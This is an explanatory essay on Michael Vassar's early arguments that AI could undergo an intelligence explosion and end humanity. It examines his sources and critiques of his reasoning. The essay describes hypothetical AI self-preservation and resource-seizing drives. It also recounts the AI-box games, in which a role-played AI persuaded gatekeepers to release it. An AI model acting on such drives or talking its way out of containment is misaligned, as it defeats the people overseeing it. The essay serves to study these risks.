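# Michael Vassar's early arguments on the intelligence explosion and AI existential risk

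## Who was Michael Vassar, and where did he state his case?

Michael Vassar is an American futurist and entrepreneur who led the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a small Californian nonprofit, from early 2009 to January 2012. During that time he argued publicly that machines could become far more intelligent than people in a very short time, that such machines would by default bring humanity to an end, and that society was poorly equipped to notice. Most scientists ignored the subject then. Vassar made his case in interviews, talks, mailing-list messages and arguments on other people's blogs. He never set out the full argument in a single paper, so it is scattered across sources of very uneven quality.

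### The vocabulary of the debate

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, means a machine that can reason and act across the range of tasks that people can, unlike a chess program, which can only play chess. A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds the best human minds in almost every field. In 1965, the British mathematician I. J. Good proposed a way the world might get from AGI to superintelligence, which he called an intelligence explosion. Designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine that beat people at all intellectual work would also beat them at designing machines. The machines it designed would be better designers still, and each gain in ability would speed up the next.

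"Singularity" is a looser word for a technological turning point. Vinge (1993), in *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity*, predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, and that the human era would end shortly afterwards. Vinge was a mathematician who also wrote science fiction, and Vassar admired his record as a forecaster. Vassar distinguished several meanings of the word, including the intelligence explosion.

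The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave existential risk its standard definition in 2002: a risk that would either wipe out intelligent life originating on Earth or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Human extinction would count, and a permanent worldwide tyranny might, but a war that killed a billion people would not if the survivors could rebuild.

The Singularity Institute used the name Friendly AI for an AI whose own goals are good for people, as opposed to one that has harmful goals and that engineers hold back with rules or locks. Vassar's main worry before AI was molecular nanotechnology, which refers to proposed machines that would build objects atom by atom.

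### The Singularity Institute and its Summit

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, founded the Singularity Institute in 2000 with money from the entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins. He first wanted to speed up AI, but came to believe that a superintelligent machine could endanger everyone, and the Institute took up the problem of how to build a safe one. In January 2013, a year after Vassar left, it became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Its website now uses the new name even in posts from 2009.

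The Institute was tiny. In the months when Vassar was leaving, it had seven staff, roughly $500,000 in the bank and an annual payroll of about $350,000, according to its update for supporters, *a brief summary of recent happenings at the singularity*.

The Singularity Institute's main public event was the Singularity Summit, a yearly conference that began at Stanford University in 2006 with the backing of the inventor Ray Kurzweil and the investor Peter Thiel. Bailey (2007) reports in *Will Super Smart Artificial Intelligences Keep Humans Around As Pets?* that about 600 people came to the second one, in San Francisco. For the 2009 Summit in New York, the Singularity Institute (2009) advertised speakers as varied as Philip Tetlock, who studies the accuracy of expert forecasts, and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber. The press release listed Vassar's own telephone number as the contact.

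Kurzweil's fame drew crowds to the Summit, but anyone who met the Institute there could easily have mistaken his optimism for its official view. He was known for cheerful predictions that technology would let people live indefinitely. A software designer's blog, Weird Things (2009), listed the Summit among the venues that promoted Kurzweil's futurology business. Vassar wrote in to object that no Kurzweil organization ran the event. The blogger replied, fairly, that Kurzweil sat on the Institute's board and featured prominently in the advertising.

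### From biochemistry to the presidency

Vassar came to the subject from outside computer science. He went to Penn State at sixteen to study biochemistry, according to *Michael Vassar*, a biography on the site of the Lifeboat Foundation, a group concerned with catastrophic risks. He later worked in several biology laboratories and at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, served with the Peace Corps in Kazakhstan, and earned a business degree at Drexel University. Just before he became president, he was chief strategist of Sir Groovy, a firm he co-founded that licensed music from independent labels to film and television producers.

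Vassar came to the field through the internet. He took part in SL4, a mailing list Yudkowsky started for people already comfortable with the most radical forecasts about technology (the letters stand for "shock level four"). He also took part in Overcoming Bias, a blog on errors in human reasoning where Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson wrote. The journalist James Barrat interviewed Vassar for his book *Our Final Invention*. In the extract published by Greater Kashmir as *Looking into the Future*, Barrat wrote that Vassar met Yudkowsky in 2003, after years of reading him online, and learned from him about a threat more pressing than nanotechnology.

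Vassar helped the Institute raise money well before he ran it. In the summer of 2007, it held a fundraising drive around a $200,000 challenge grant, in which large donors matched what others gave. The Lifeboat biography credits Vassar with raising that sum. In his own account, he claimed a major role in arranging the matching funds. His slightly more modest version is probably safer to rely on.

The fullest description of what he did as president is a letter of thanks in MIRI's *January 2013 Newsletter* (2013). He nearly doubled the budget between 2009 and 2011 and made the Summit attractive enough that Singularity University, an educational venture linked to Kurzweil, bought it in a sale that closed in December 2012. He also built relationships with academics, among them the philosopher David Chalmers and the physicist Max Tegmark. Perhaps his largest contribution, according to the letter,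 was getting people to meet in person. He began gathering a group in New York in 2006 and 2007, and several of its early members joined the Institute's staff. Later, with Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman, he set up a visiting fellows program that brought people together in the San Francisco Bay Area. Letters of thanks tend to be generous, but this one is consistent with the other records of Vassar, who mostly organized and talked, and wrote comparatively little.

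Vassar left the Singularity Institute in stages. In *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director*, his successor, Luke Muehlhauser, told supporters that Vassar was starting a medical company and would keep the title of president but, at his own suggestion, draw no salary. He formally left in January 2012, according to MIRI's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Progress Report, January 2012* (2012), which calls the company Personalized Medicine. The 2013 newsletter calls it Panacea Research, and the short biography in Edge's *Michael Vassar* lists him as co-founder and chief science officer of MetaMed Research. These appear to be successive names for one venture, which sold clients custom reviews of the medical literature and had closed by April 2015.

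### What he said he would do

Vassar introduced himself to the Institute's supporters in a February 2009 blog post, MIRI's *Introducing Myself*, which described his qualifications and then a program of work.

Vassar wanted the Institute's fellows and outside scholars with grants to do more research and publish it. His examples of such research were two chapters Yudkowsky had written for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, an Oxford University Press volume, and a work on machine superintelligence by Shane Legg. Legg, who had won a prize from the Institute's Canadian arm, co-founded the AI company DeepMind soon afterwards.

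He also planned to survey experts, inside and outside universities, about when advanced AI might arrive and how dangerous it might be. He described software, then nearly finished, for people who make forecasts about technology. A user would enter probabilities for several related events, and the program would identify inconsistencies. For example, someone might give a 20 percent chance to human-level AI by 2040 and a 30 percent chance to superintelligence by the same year. If superintelligence requires human-level AI first, these estimates are inconsistent, because an event can't be more probable than something it requires. Such mistakes are easy to make when the estimates are spread over a dozen questions. Salamon, Rolf Nelson, Steven Rayhawk and Thomas McCabe had worked on the tool, and Vassar hoped to make it public so that people could plan from a consistent set of beliefs. He also foresaw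 later studies of the psychological biases that distort thinking about AI.

Vassar deliberately focused much of this program on how people think about AI, more than on the machines themselves. He called such work an indirect contribution, and it matches his conviction that poor human judgment was a large part of the danger. The post doesn't argue that advanced AI could be catastrophic, because he was writing to donors and volunteers who already accepted this. It is therefore good evidence of his priorities but gives almost none of his reasons.

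The promise to publish was only partly kept. MIRI's 2013 newsletter reported more peer-reviewed publications for 2012 than for all earlier years together, so the years under Vassar cannot have produced many. Muehlhauser defended the old practice, saying that journals took between four months and two years, that their reviewers disliked odd-sounding ideas, and that more people read Yudkowsky's blog posts anyway. He estimated that the Institute had finished the thinking for 30 to 40 papers that nobody had found time to write. As an executive director appealing for researchers, he had reason to round that number up. But his explanation is believable, and it partly accounts for why Vassar, whose circle considered an argument made once people had heard it, never published his own case in a journal either.

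### The surviving record

Vassar's own writing is the most reliable source for his views, though not much of it is about AI. His longer texts, such as "Corporate Cornucopia" and a defense proposal written with the nanotechnology researcher Robert Freitas, deal with molecular nanotechnology. The main written source on AI is his three-round exchange with the blog Weird Things, which the blog announced in August 2009. The blogger printed Vassar's paragraphs with his own replies between them, so there is little doubt who wrote what. The first round is mostly about Kurzweil and the price of Summit tickets.

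A message Vassar sent to the SL4 list matters more for the argument, because in it he tied human irrationality to the danger of even a modestly intelligent machine. Quotewise's *President of the Singularity Institute* reproduces the message from Wikiquote, without a date or the surrounding discussion. A copy of a copy deserves some caution, although the vocabulary is very much that of the list.

Vassar was the guest on The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe's *SGU Episode 218* (2009), a podcast by a group of scientific skeptics, on 23 September 2009. The interview starts about 26 minutes into the program. A partial transcript covers a little over four minutes of the interview, beginning roughly twenty minutes into it, and keeps his hesitations and the hosts' interruptions. The hosts did not share his assumptions, and under their questioning he had to say what he meant by a safe AI. The transcript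 is a small sample, however, and he was improvising. *October 21, 2009 Episode* (Cobb, 2009), another audio interview from that autumn, covers the limits of human reasoning and public resistance to the Singularity. Vassar shares its 27 minutes with the Institute's Michael Anissimov.

The only record of Vassar's most systematic talk is a listener's outline. In March 2011 he sat on a panel at the South by Southwest conference in Austin with Doug Lenat, who was building a large database of common-sense knowledge, and the transhumanist Natasha Vita-More. William Hertling published his notes in *The SINGULARITY*. Hertling arrived late and missed much of Lenat's talk, but Vassar's comes after it in the notes. The bigger problem is that the notes are compressed bullet points in Hertling's wording, and they may omit steps in Vassar's reasoning.

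Hertling's notes can be partly checked against a short first-person statement by Vassar for the same panel, preserved in The Kurzweil Library's *Will supercomputing intelligences outsmart human-level intelligence?* (2011). Both divide the Singularity into three parts, and in both Vassar says that the time in which deliberate human choices can shape the future is running out. Hertling adds the year 2030. He seems to have recorded the shared points accurately, but his notes are the only source for the finer links in the argument.

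Journalists' quotations are the most vivid part of the record and the hardest to use. Big Think's *Singularity Summit 2010* quotes Vassar as saying that either robots will kill everyone you love or you will all live forever. The quotation appears above an extract from an article about the Summit's opening reception, without what he said before or after it. Barrat's book quotes him at greater length, and Barrat met him at home, but he chose the quotations for his own book about the dangers of AI. Big Think's 2015 interview, *Better-Than-Human AI Would Undoubtedly Eradicate Us, with Michael Vassar*, is a clear summary of his eventual views but a poor guide to how he argued in 2009.

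In October 2025, Vassar spoke with the journalist Cade Metz, and Davis transcribed the conversation in *conversation among cade metz michael vassar jessica taylor*. Asked what his aim had been in 2008, Vassar said that everyone's goal had been to get people to attend to some "fairly simple, short, intuitive logical arguments" and to check whether those could be made rigorous. He was recalling this seventeen years later, and much that had happened since colored his memory.

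### Whose ideas were they?

"Everyone" in that recollection includes Yudkowsky, and most of what Vassar said about machines was widely shared at the Institute. The idea of the intelligence explosion goes back to Good. Yudkowsky had developed it at length before Vassar took office, mainly in a debate on Overcoming Bias with Hanson, who doubted that one AI project could race ahead of the rest of the world. Their collected debate runs to around sixty chapters and is far more detailed than anything by Vassar on the subject. It is the better source for the full technical argument of the period.

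Friendly AI was also the Institute's doctrine. When the podcast hosts pressed Vassar on how to keep a superintelligence harmless, he described what he called the Institute's long-standing approach of giving the machine good goals from the beginning.

Vassar acknowledged his debt to other thinkers. In the South by Southwest statement he described his work as exploring and integrating the visions of Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky. In 2015 he told Big Think that others had written extensively about why the conclusion was nearly unavoidable, and he pointed out that Bostrom had been writing well on these matters for about twenty years before scholars paid attention.

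Vassar and Yudkowsky still differed in some ways. According to Vassar's Lifeboat Foundation biography, from his time at Sir Groovy, he supported the Institute's Friendly AI proposal but doubted that it was realistic. The biography also describes him as concluding that the world, seen as a kind of collective mind, had been dying since the First World War, and that important progress would have to come from small groups of people. Yudkowsky wrote a great deal about irrationality, but mostly about the errors of individuals. Vassar talked more about governments, markets and universities, and about how prestige determines whose warnings get a hearing.

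## Why did he expect an intelligence explosion?

Vassar gave his most systematic explanation at South by Southwest in March 2011, on a panel with Doug Lenat and Natasha Vita-More. All three took the Singularity seriously but expected it to come about in different ways. In the excerpts The Kurzweil Library published, Lenat said the bottleneck was software, not hardware. He hoped that millions of people would soon be talking to Cyc, his common-sense database, and would help it "cross that finish line in 2012". Vita-More expected change to come in surges, with people improving their own minds along the way. Vassar began with the word "Singularity".

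### Three meanings of "singularity"

Some people, he said, just mean progress, and wanted a new word because "progress" had begun to sound old-fashioned. Others mean the appearance of any superhuman intelligence, the sense Vinge made popular. On this view, a forecaster can extend present trends only until minds the forecaster can't follow start making the important decisions. The remaining sense is the intelligence explosion, which Hertling noted down as AI plus the exponential feedback loops that result from it.

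Progress might continue for a century without an intelligence explosion, and superhuman intelligence need not begin with a machine that redesigns itself. Vinge (2010), in *The Technological Singularity*, listed four routes to it: AI, the enhancement of human minds, computer networks combined with their users, and vast numbers of tiny linked sensors and processors. Vassar took a similarly broad view in his statement for the panel. He treated the visions of Vinge, Kurzweil and Yudkowsky as stages in the evolution of information processing, with Vinge's the earliest, and he expected "superhuman collective intelligences" at that stage. People could therefore lose their influence over the future before any explosion began.

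He thought the stages together would probably make the 22nd century more different from the 20th than the 20th is from the Cambrian, the period about half a billion years ago when complex animals multiplied. Vinge had compared the Singularity to the Cambrian eight months earlier.

Vassar offered four arguments that bear on all this. Only some of them support an explosion in the strict sense.

### A little deliberation goes a long way

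At the panel Vassar rested the explosion on a claim about deliberate thinking. In Hertling's notes the reasoning runs roughly as follows:

1. Human intellectual progress has depended on how much structured, deliberate thinking people do.
2. Hundreds of years ago they did very little, and even today it makes up a small part of all thought.
3. That small amount has gone a long way.
4. Computer thought is likely to be far more deliberate.
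5. Intelligence should therefore accelerate very rapidly.

This argument is attractive because it doesn't require any single step of the machine's reasoning to be better than a person's. Suppose, for illustration, that people deliberate for 2 percent of their thinking time. A machine that reasoned only as well as a careful scientist, but did so all the time, would deliberate fifty times as much.

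The third premise is the doubtful one. Over the same centuries people also acquired printing, better instruments, larger populations and a growing stock of earlier results, and deliberation may have achieved little without them. The gain is also limited, because a machine that already deliberates all the time can't deliberate any more.

More recent AI systems provide a partial test. Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, reports measurements by METR, which evaluates AI models. METR measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person, and estimates the length at which a model succeeds about half the time. The figure was about 4 minutes for GPT-4 in 2023 and 40 minutes in 2024 for o1, which OpenAI had trained to reason through a problem at length before answering. This tenfold gain fits Vassar's claim. But the figure had already risen eightfold between 2022 and 2023, from about 30 seconds,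 without such training, so deliberation can't explain all of the progress since 2022.

### How far people are from rational

In his message to the SL4 list, which Quotewise reproduces, Vassar wrote that human rationality exists but barely registers on precise instruments. He also held that a mind becomes more rational as it improves itself. He concluded that people start so far from rational that haphazard self-improvement would leave little of the original person, and that "a highly rational infrahuman GAI would still be a massive existential threat", where "infrahuman GAI" means a general AI below the human level.

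He distinguished rationality from intelligence. A chess player who looks only two moves ahead but never overlooks anything in them will beat many players who look further ahead but blunder. A machine with weaker abilities than people might likewise beat them by making fewer mistakes. This conclusion doesn't require an intelligence explosion, so it would hold even if self-improvement soon stalled. It does require human errors to be a large disadvantage, and he doesn't estimate how large in the message.

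Richard Loosemore, an AI researcher on the same list, thought the whole account of human irrationality was exaggerated. Loosemore (2006), in *Loosemore's Collected Writings on SL4*, was a reply to Yudkowsky, who had posted a passage about the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. They had described to students a woman called Linda, who was outspoken and concerned about discrimination, and asked whether she was more likely to be a bank teller or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. Of 142 students, 85 percent chose the feminist bank teller, which can't be more likely because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

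Loosemore replied that people in ordinary conversation fill in what a question leaves out. When "a bank teller" is listed beside "a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement", it sounds like "a bank teller who is not active in the feminist movement", and the students answered sensibly if they read it that way.

In another experiment, separate groups judged one event each, so nobody could compare the options. Students gave a higher probability to a deadly flood following a Californian earthquake than other students gave to a deadly flood anywhere in North America. Loosemore suggested that the people who rated floods in general had not thought of an earthquake. He conceded that he had only shown this explanation to be possible and that someone would have to test it.

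Loosemore's account of Linda is reasonable, but his account of the flood helps Vassar, because overlooking an important cause until someone else mentions it is the sort of mistake that matters in forecasting. His broader complaint is stronger: researchers who regard the mind as badly designed may never notice what it does well. Habits that produce errors in a quiz can serve people well elsewhere, so quiz errors are a poor guide to how much a machine would gain by avoiding them.

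### The least intelligent a general intelligence can be

In her 2009 Summit talk, *Shaping the intelligence explosion*, Salamon quoted Vassar: "Humans are the stupidest a system could be, and still be generally intelligent." She argued that evolution raised intelligence slowly and blindly until, perhaps 100,000 years ago, our ancestors had just enough of it to make culture. Culture then changed their lives too quickly for evolution to make them much cleverer. If so, humans are still close to the level at which general intelligence first appeared.

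Salamon used AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal learner, to suggest how far intelligence could extend above the human level. AIXI considers every computable pattern that fits its data. She said it could deduce the laws of physics from a video clip of the auditorium, and she judged the distance from humans to AIXI to be far greater than the distance from cats to humans. She called AIXI a theoretical toy. No real computer could run it in full, so it shows how much information the data contain, not how much a machine that could be built would extract.

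This is a good argument that people are only a little above the threshold, since a species that gains intelligence in small steps will be just past it when it first crosses. But it doesn't show how hard further gains in intelligence would be.

Salamon had separate reasons for expecting the climb to be fast, and they bear on speed much more directly than the remark she borrowed from Vassar. Anyone can copy software, so a second digital mind would cost very little after the first, and billions of personal computers already existed to run the copies. Programmers could alter a digital mind and test the result in minutes, whereas raising a human child takes about twenty years. Each improvement would also make the machines better at finding the next.

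### Vinge's forecasts and the year 2030

Vassar also argued from Vinge's forecasting record. Vinge had made forecasts by extending trends and asking how they would change the world. Vassar considered the results amazing and gave computer-generated imagery as an example. By his account, the method stopped working around 2030. Vassar reasoned that since Vinge had been right before, he was probably right about the Singularity too. The years up to 2030 were therefore, in Hertling's wording, "the entire window of opportunity we have to affect history".

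This is the weakest of the four arguments. Hertling's notes don't include a count of Vinge's misses, and without one a few striking successes prove little. More seriously, the failure of a forecasting method is not evidence of an upheaval. Weather forecasts are useless more than a couple of weeks ahead, even when the weather stays normal.

Vinge's own account of the date was also different. In July 2010 he recalled writing in 1993 that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and he said he still held to that schedule. Since 2030 was the end of his range, someone who trusted Vinge should have concluded that the Singularity might come at any time from 2005 on. Vinge was also less pessimistic about what would follow, because he thought people might keep up with the early events and perhaps influence them. He saw the variety of routes to a Singularity as one of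 the strongest reasons to expect one.

Opinions around the Institute's conference varied widely on timing. Forbes' *The Transhumanists* (2009) gave Kurzweil's date for machines surpassing human intelligence as 2029 and reported that others thought it was still 40 to 100 years away. In a later remark, also on Quotewise, Vassar gave a range rather than a single year, placing a "fairly total cultural transition" between 2020 and "2035 or so".

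### What decides whether intelligence explodes

Vassar never wrote down a model of how machine intelligence would grow. A very simple one, which is not his, helps to show what his arguments leave open:

dI/dt = cI^p

Here I is the level of machine intelligence, t is time, and dI/dt is the speed at which intelligence rises. The constant c sets the general pace, and the exponent p sets how strongly existing intelligence speeds up further gains. Suppose I starts at 1 and c is 0.1 per year, so intelligence at first grows by 10 percent a year whatever the value of p.

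| Value of p | After 5 years | After 9 years | After 20 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 4 | 36 |
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 7.4 | about 22,000 |
| 2 | 2 | 10 | no finite value | no finite value |

The rows are hard to tell apart for the first five years. With p at 1, growth is exponential, and intelligence doubles about every seven years. With p below 1, intelligence keeps rising, but each doubling takes longer than the last. With p at 2, the first doubling takes five years, the next two and a half, and the next one and a quarter, so infinitely many doublings would fit within ten years. Physical limits would make the equation fail before intelligence became infinite, but that might happen only at a level far above any human.

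Salamon's colleague Yudkowsky (2013) later made the same issue the center of a long technical report, *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He compared it to a nuclear reactor, whose behavior depends on how many new neutrons each neutron produces on average. If the average is below one, the reaction dies away. In the first reactor, in Chicago in 1942, it was 1.0006, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until Enrico Fermi's team shut it down. In a bomb it may be about 2.3. Yudkowsky asked what the corresponding figure would be for a mind that works on improving itself, and he sketched three possible outcomes, a "fizzle", a "combustion" and an explosion. He loosely associated the combustion with Hanson, who expected an economy full of machine workers to double every month to a year.

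He quoted a condition from Chalmers, the "proportionality thesis," that an increase in a designer's intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of what it can design. If every generation takes equally long to design, this gives exponential growth, a result that *Why AI may not foom* derives from a differential equation. The runaway row of the table also requires smarter designers to work faster. A more elaborate set of equations in the same essay gave an extremely sharp takeoff under many different settings, so a modeler's choice of equation can determine much of the answer.

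Yudkowsky had some evidence for high returns. Evolution did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as it had needed to get from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*, which suggests that improvements in brains were not becoming drastically harder to find. People have also made all their progress since then without being able to enlarge or speed up their brains, which an AI could do. But he also presented the opposing argument that many computing problems need exponentially more computing power for each equal step in performance. *Why an Intelligence Explosion might be a Low-Priority Global Risk* raises the same concern, arguing that a machine might find that looking for a better design takes more resources than the improvement is worth, and that it would do better to get improved sensors or pursue its goals.

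Vassar's points about deliberation, irrationality and the lowly position of humans have little bearing on this question. They are reasons to think that intelligence can go far beyond the human level, or that a machine would start with a large advantage, but they don't determine p. Suppose that perfect deliberation immediately made a machine a hundred times more intelligent. With p at 0.5, its absolute progress would become ten times faster, but its percentage growth would fall to a tenth of the earlier rate. The machine could be far superior to people while its percentage growth continued to slow.

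At the panel, he came closest to stating a growth law when he mentioned Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on a chip. He said that if information processing kept following it, everyone would at a certain point improve at the same pace. That would be fast but steady exponential growth rather than an explosion.

### The trillion-dollar sum

Vassar's only surviving calculation is an estimate of future research spending, from his 2009 debate with Greg Fish of Weird Things. Fish had written that reaching the world Kurzweil predicted for 2045 would take tens if not hundreds of billions of dollars of research. Vassar agreed, and said that this was why Kurzweil had named 2045 and not 2011. He then assumed that half of all research spending over the next 36 years would go to fields such as biotechnology, computer science, nanotechnology and electronics, and that a tenth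 of that half would go to relevant work. He put the total for relevant work at nearly a trillion dollars.

For half of a tenth, or 5 percent, of research spending to come to a trillion dollars, the world would have to spend $20 trillion on research over the 36 years, or about $550 billion a year. This agrees with his remark that global spending ran to "many hundreds of billions" annually. He did not account for growth in spending. If spending rose by 3 percent a year from that level, the relevant share would come to about $1.8 trillion.

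Fish didn't dispute the multiplication, but he objected that funding a field doesn't mean funding a particular goal within it. He said that thousands of projects in nanotechnology and computer science had nothing to do with AI or faster computers, and that turning people into immortal machines would take decades of funding for that specific purpose. He was right that Vassar had assumed his 10 percent. But Fish defined useful research too narrowly, because work done for one purpose often serves another. For example, AI researchers trained neural networks on graphics chips that engineers had developed for video games.

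Vassar was defending Kurzweil's date and the expectation of steady progress that came with it. An intelligence explosion would make such a budget almost irrelevant, since machines would soon do most of the research. The index in Weird Things' *technological singularity* lists Kurzweil and the Singularity as the subject of the second round too. Vassar had already told Fish that he saw little technical disagreement between them, and he called Fish's article "Visions of a Digital Doomsday" totally reasonable.

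### AI research by AI in 2026

Vassar and his contemporaries could only guess at what would happen when AI helped to improve itself. One commenter on Yudkowsky's Overcoming Bias post about the subject pointed out that computers had helped to design their successors for decades, so the feedback was not new. The commenter expected the dramatic change to come when people dropped out of the loop and it could run at full speed, and this distinction is still useful for reading the recent figures.

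People now do less of the work. By mid-2026, Claude models were writing at least 80 percent of the code at Anthropic, the company that makes them. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* also describes an internal comparison in which Claude chose the next step at difficult moments in real research. Its choice was at least as good as the human researcher's 51 percent of the time in November 2025 and 64 percent in April 2026.

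Automating a large share of a project speeds it up less than one might expect. If AI did half of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, one task after another, the project would go only twice as fast. At 90 percent it would go ten times as fast, and at 99 percent a hundred times. The last tasks to be automated therefore matter most, and many tasks could be among them. Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* divides the work of a leading AI company into more than sixty tasks and rates how far AI can do each.

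Open-ended research appears to be one of the tasks that are hard to automate. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, from AI as Normal Technology, explains that agents now make progress on the usual benchmarks, but these cover only narrow tasks whose results are easy to check.

In each of two harder case studies from the same article, agents had six days to answer the central question of an unpublished paper. They completed all the engineering without help, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

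None of this settles the value of p. The task lengths that Clark reports rose eightfold, tenfold and ninefold in successive years, reaching about six hours in 2025 and twelve by the spring of 2026. That is close to steady exponential growth. The Next Web reports that the doubling time has shortened from about seven months to four, which looks more like the runaway case. But companies were also buying far more computing power during that period, and we can't tell from the curve how much of the gain came from AI improving AI.

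Hardware could also slow the process. In Anthropic's most extreme scenario, as reported in The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code*, AI improves itself without people and only the supply of computing power limits the pace. Google had not reached that stage by the autumn of 2026. According to the forecasting company FutureSearch (2026), the documentation for Google's Gemini 4 Argon model lists both of Google's warning thresholds for automated AI research as not reached. FutureSearch gave a roughly 30 percent chance that Google would report crossing one by late 2027.

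## Why did he think superintelligent AI would end humanity by default?

Vassar explained the danger most directly on The Skeptics' Guide to the Universe in September 2009, when a host asked how anyone could keep a self-improving machine from deciding that humanity was irrelevant. When the host assumed that the Institute favored something like Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, fictional rules that forbid robots to harm people, Vassar said it definitely did not. In his view, a superintelligence would do whatever its goals required and nobody could stop it, so the outcome depended entirely on the goals it started with.

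### The machine that wants ice cream

"You never constrain a god," Vassar told the hosts, and he called constraint in the most general sense "suicide". The Institute had run a media campaign against Asimov's laws, which he remembered as "Three Laws Bad". Rules and safeguards matter only if the machine's goals differ from its makers', and by then the makers have already made the serious mistake. A machine much cleverer than its makers would need to find only one gap in their precautions.

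Yudkowsky had tried a version of this with people. He played an AI locked inside a computer, another person played a Gatekeeper who could let it out, and they bet up to thousands of dollars on the result. James Barrat writes, in an extract published by Greater Kashmir, that the AI got out in three of five games. That is a tiny sample, but if one person can sometimes talk another into letting an AI out, it would be rash to rely on human guards to contain a superintelligence.

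Vassar thought constraining a machine was unnecessary anyway, because it isn't born with instincts and impulses as a child is. It has only the features its designers give it, and they "get to designate all of its preferences".

The host then raised a better objection, that a machine might be harmless at first but become malignant as it rewrote itself. Vassar replied that a change of goals doesn't count as an improvement. He said an AI that wants ice cream will "never, however smart it becomes, decide that it ...".

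To use invented numbers, suppose the machine expects to make a million tubs of ice cream if it keeps its goal, and a thousand if it rewrites itself to prefer candy. It has to judge the rewrite by its current goal, and the rewrite would mean 999,000 fewer tubs.

The host pointed out that such a machine might still decide that the best way to make ice cream was out of human brains, and Vassar agreed. The machine can learn new methods without changing its goal, so a stable goal protects people only if it was good to begin with. If the makers give the machine the wrong goal, it will keep that goal permanently.

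His remedy was to build an AI whose goal was to create human value. People find it hard to say what they value, so the machine would probably have to find out by looking at human brains. When the host asked whether it would value human life, Vassar said no, it would value "whatever it is that humans value". People presumably value their lives highly, so the difference may be small in practice. But people also disagree with each other and want things they later regret. In the surviving excerpt, he didn't explain how the machine should decide which wishes count.

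His reply about drift correctly explains why a machine would not want to change its goals, but not how it would avoid changing them by mistake. Programmers often introduce bugs accidentally, and a machine rewriting its own code might do the same.

Vassar also limited the claim to a single AI, and he excluded "an economy, or an ecosystem" of them, anything that involves randomness, and anything made from a human. He called changes in goals "accidents or compromises", which suggests why he excluded these cases. Rival machines might agree to build a successor that pursues a mixture of their aims. If they competed instead, the ones most devoted to growth could outnumber the others without any machine changing its goals. Random alterations could damage a goal, and a mind copied from a person might keep the human tendency to change goals.

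The first of these exceptions covers the economy of machine workers that Hanson expected, so Vassar's claim about stable goals applies mainly to a world in which one AI improves itself fast enough to leave all others behind.

### Why most goals leave no room for people

The podcast excerpt explains why a machine would keep a bad goal, but not why the goal would be bad in the first place. Vassar filled this gap in his Big Think interview of February 2015, three years after he left the Institute. He started from the decision theory of John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, who proved in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences are consistent in certain ways behaves as if it were maximizing an average:

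EV(a) = Σ P(o | a) × V(o)

Here a is an action, o is a possible outcome, P(o | a) is the probability of the outcome if the agent takes the action, and V(o) is the value the agent places on that outcome. The agent picks the action with the highest total.

Suppose the ice cream machine can buy milk and be sure of a thousand tubs, or seize every dairy farm on Earth with a 90 percent chance of a billion tubs and a 10 percent chance of none. Buying milk scores 1,000 and seizing the farms scores 900 million. The machine would seize the farms even without any hostility toward farmers, because they don't appear in V.

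Vassar connected this with what the AI researcher Steve Omohundro called "basic AI drives". Omohundro expected almost any goal-directed system to tend to stay switched on, gather resources and protect its goals from change. These tendencies are useful for nearly any goal, including making ice cream.

Vassar then argued that a value function "uniquely specifies some configuration of matter in the universe", the one it ranks highest. A powerful enough AI will rearrange the world in a way that doesn't preserve human values unless that configuration suits them, which would take a great deal of planning.

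This last step is too strong. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't restrict what an agent values, and many outcomes can tie for best. If the machine gave the highest possible value to having a thousand tubs and no extra value to having more, it could be satisfied in countless worlds where the farmers were left alone. It might still take over a few farms to be surer of getting its thousand, so a modest goal doesn't guarantee safety. But Vassar's conclusion follows much more easily if the AI's goal can always be satisfied further, and he didn't show that an advanced AI must have such a goal.

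### How certain was he?

Vassar's public statements about the outcome became more definite over the years, although they were not all about the same thing. In the Forbes article *Machine Intelligence*, Myers (2009) quoted him as saying that people after the Singularity would be "as powerless as jellyfish are in today's world". This comparison describes powerlessness, not necessarily extinction, since jellyfish have survived alongside humans, who mostly ignore them.

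In a remark that Big Think printed in 2010, Vassar said that either robots would kill everyone or people would live forever, but he didn't say how likely each outcome was. By 2015, he said that if people invented greater-than-human AI "without due caution", human extinction would be "all but certain" very soon afterward. He added that nobody could intelligently, honestly and reasonably be uncertain about the argument.

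The words "without due caution" matter because Vassar never asked people to give up on AGI. He told Barrat that they should try to develop it with "much more scrupulous caution than would be necessary for dealing with Ebola or plutonium". The comparison conveys only how much care he wanted. Laboratories handle Ebola and plutonium safely largely by containing them, but he had told the podcast hosts that containing a superintelligence was hopeless, so the care had to go into choosing the machine's goals.

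### Would good goals be enough?

Holden Karnofsky, co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, criticized this remedy in a 2012 post about the Institute. He imagined that its researchers had built a superintelligence with a "Friendly" goal and had a formal argument for its safety, which a hundred of the world's smartest and most relevantly experienced people had checked. If the researchers then switched the machine on, he put the chance of a disaster at more than 90 percent.

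Karnofsky listed several ways the plan could fail. The researchers might make mistakes when translating the right values into mathematics, or they might state their values perfectly and discover too late that those values led to terrible outcomes. Even if the goal were flawless, the machine's model of the world might be wrong, and the error might not become apparent until the machine had already changed a great deal. He quoted a comment by Wei Dai, who pointed out that cryptographers still publish faulty security proofs after decades of practice.

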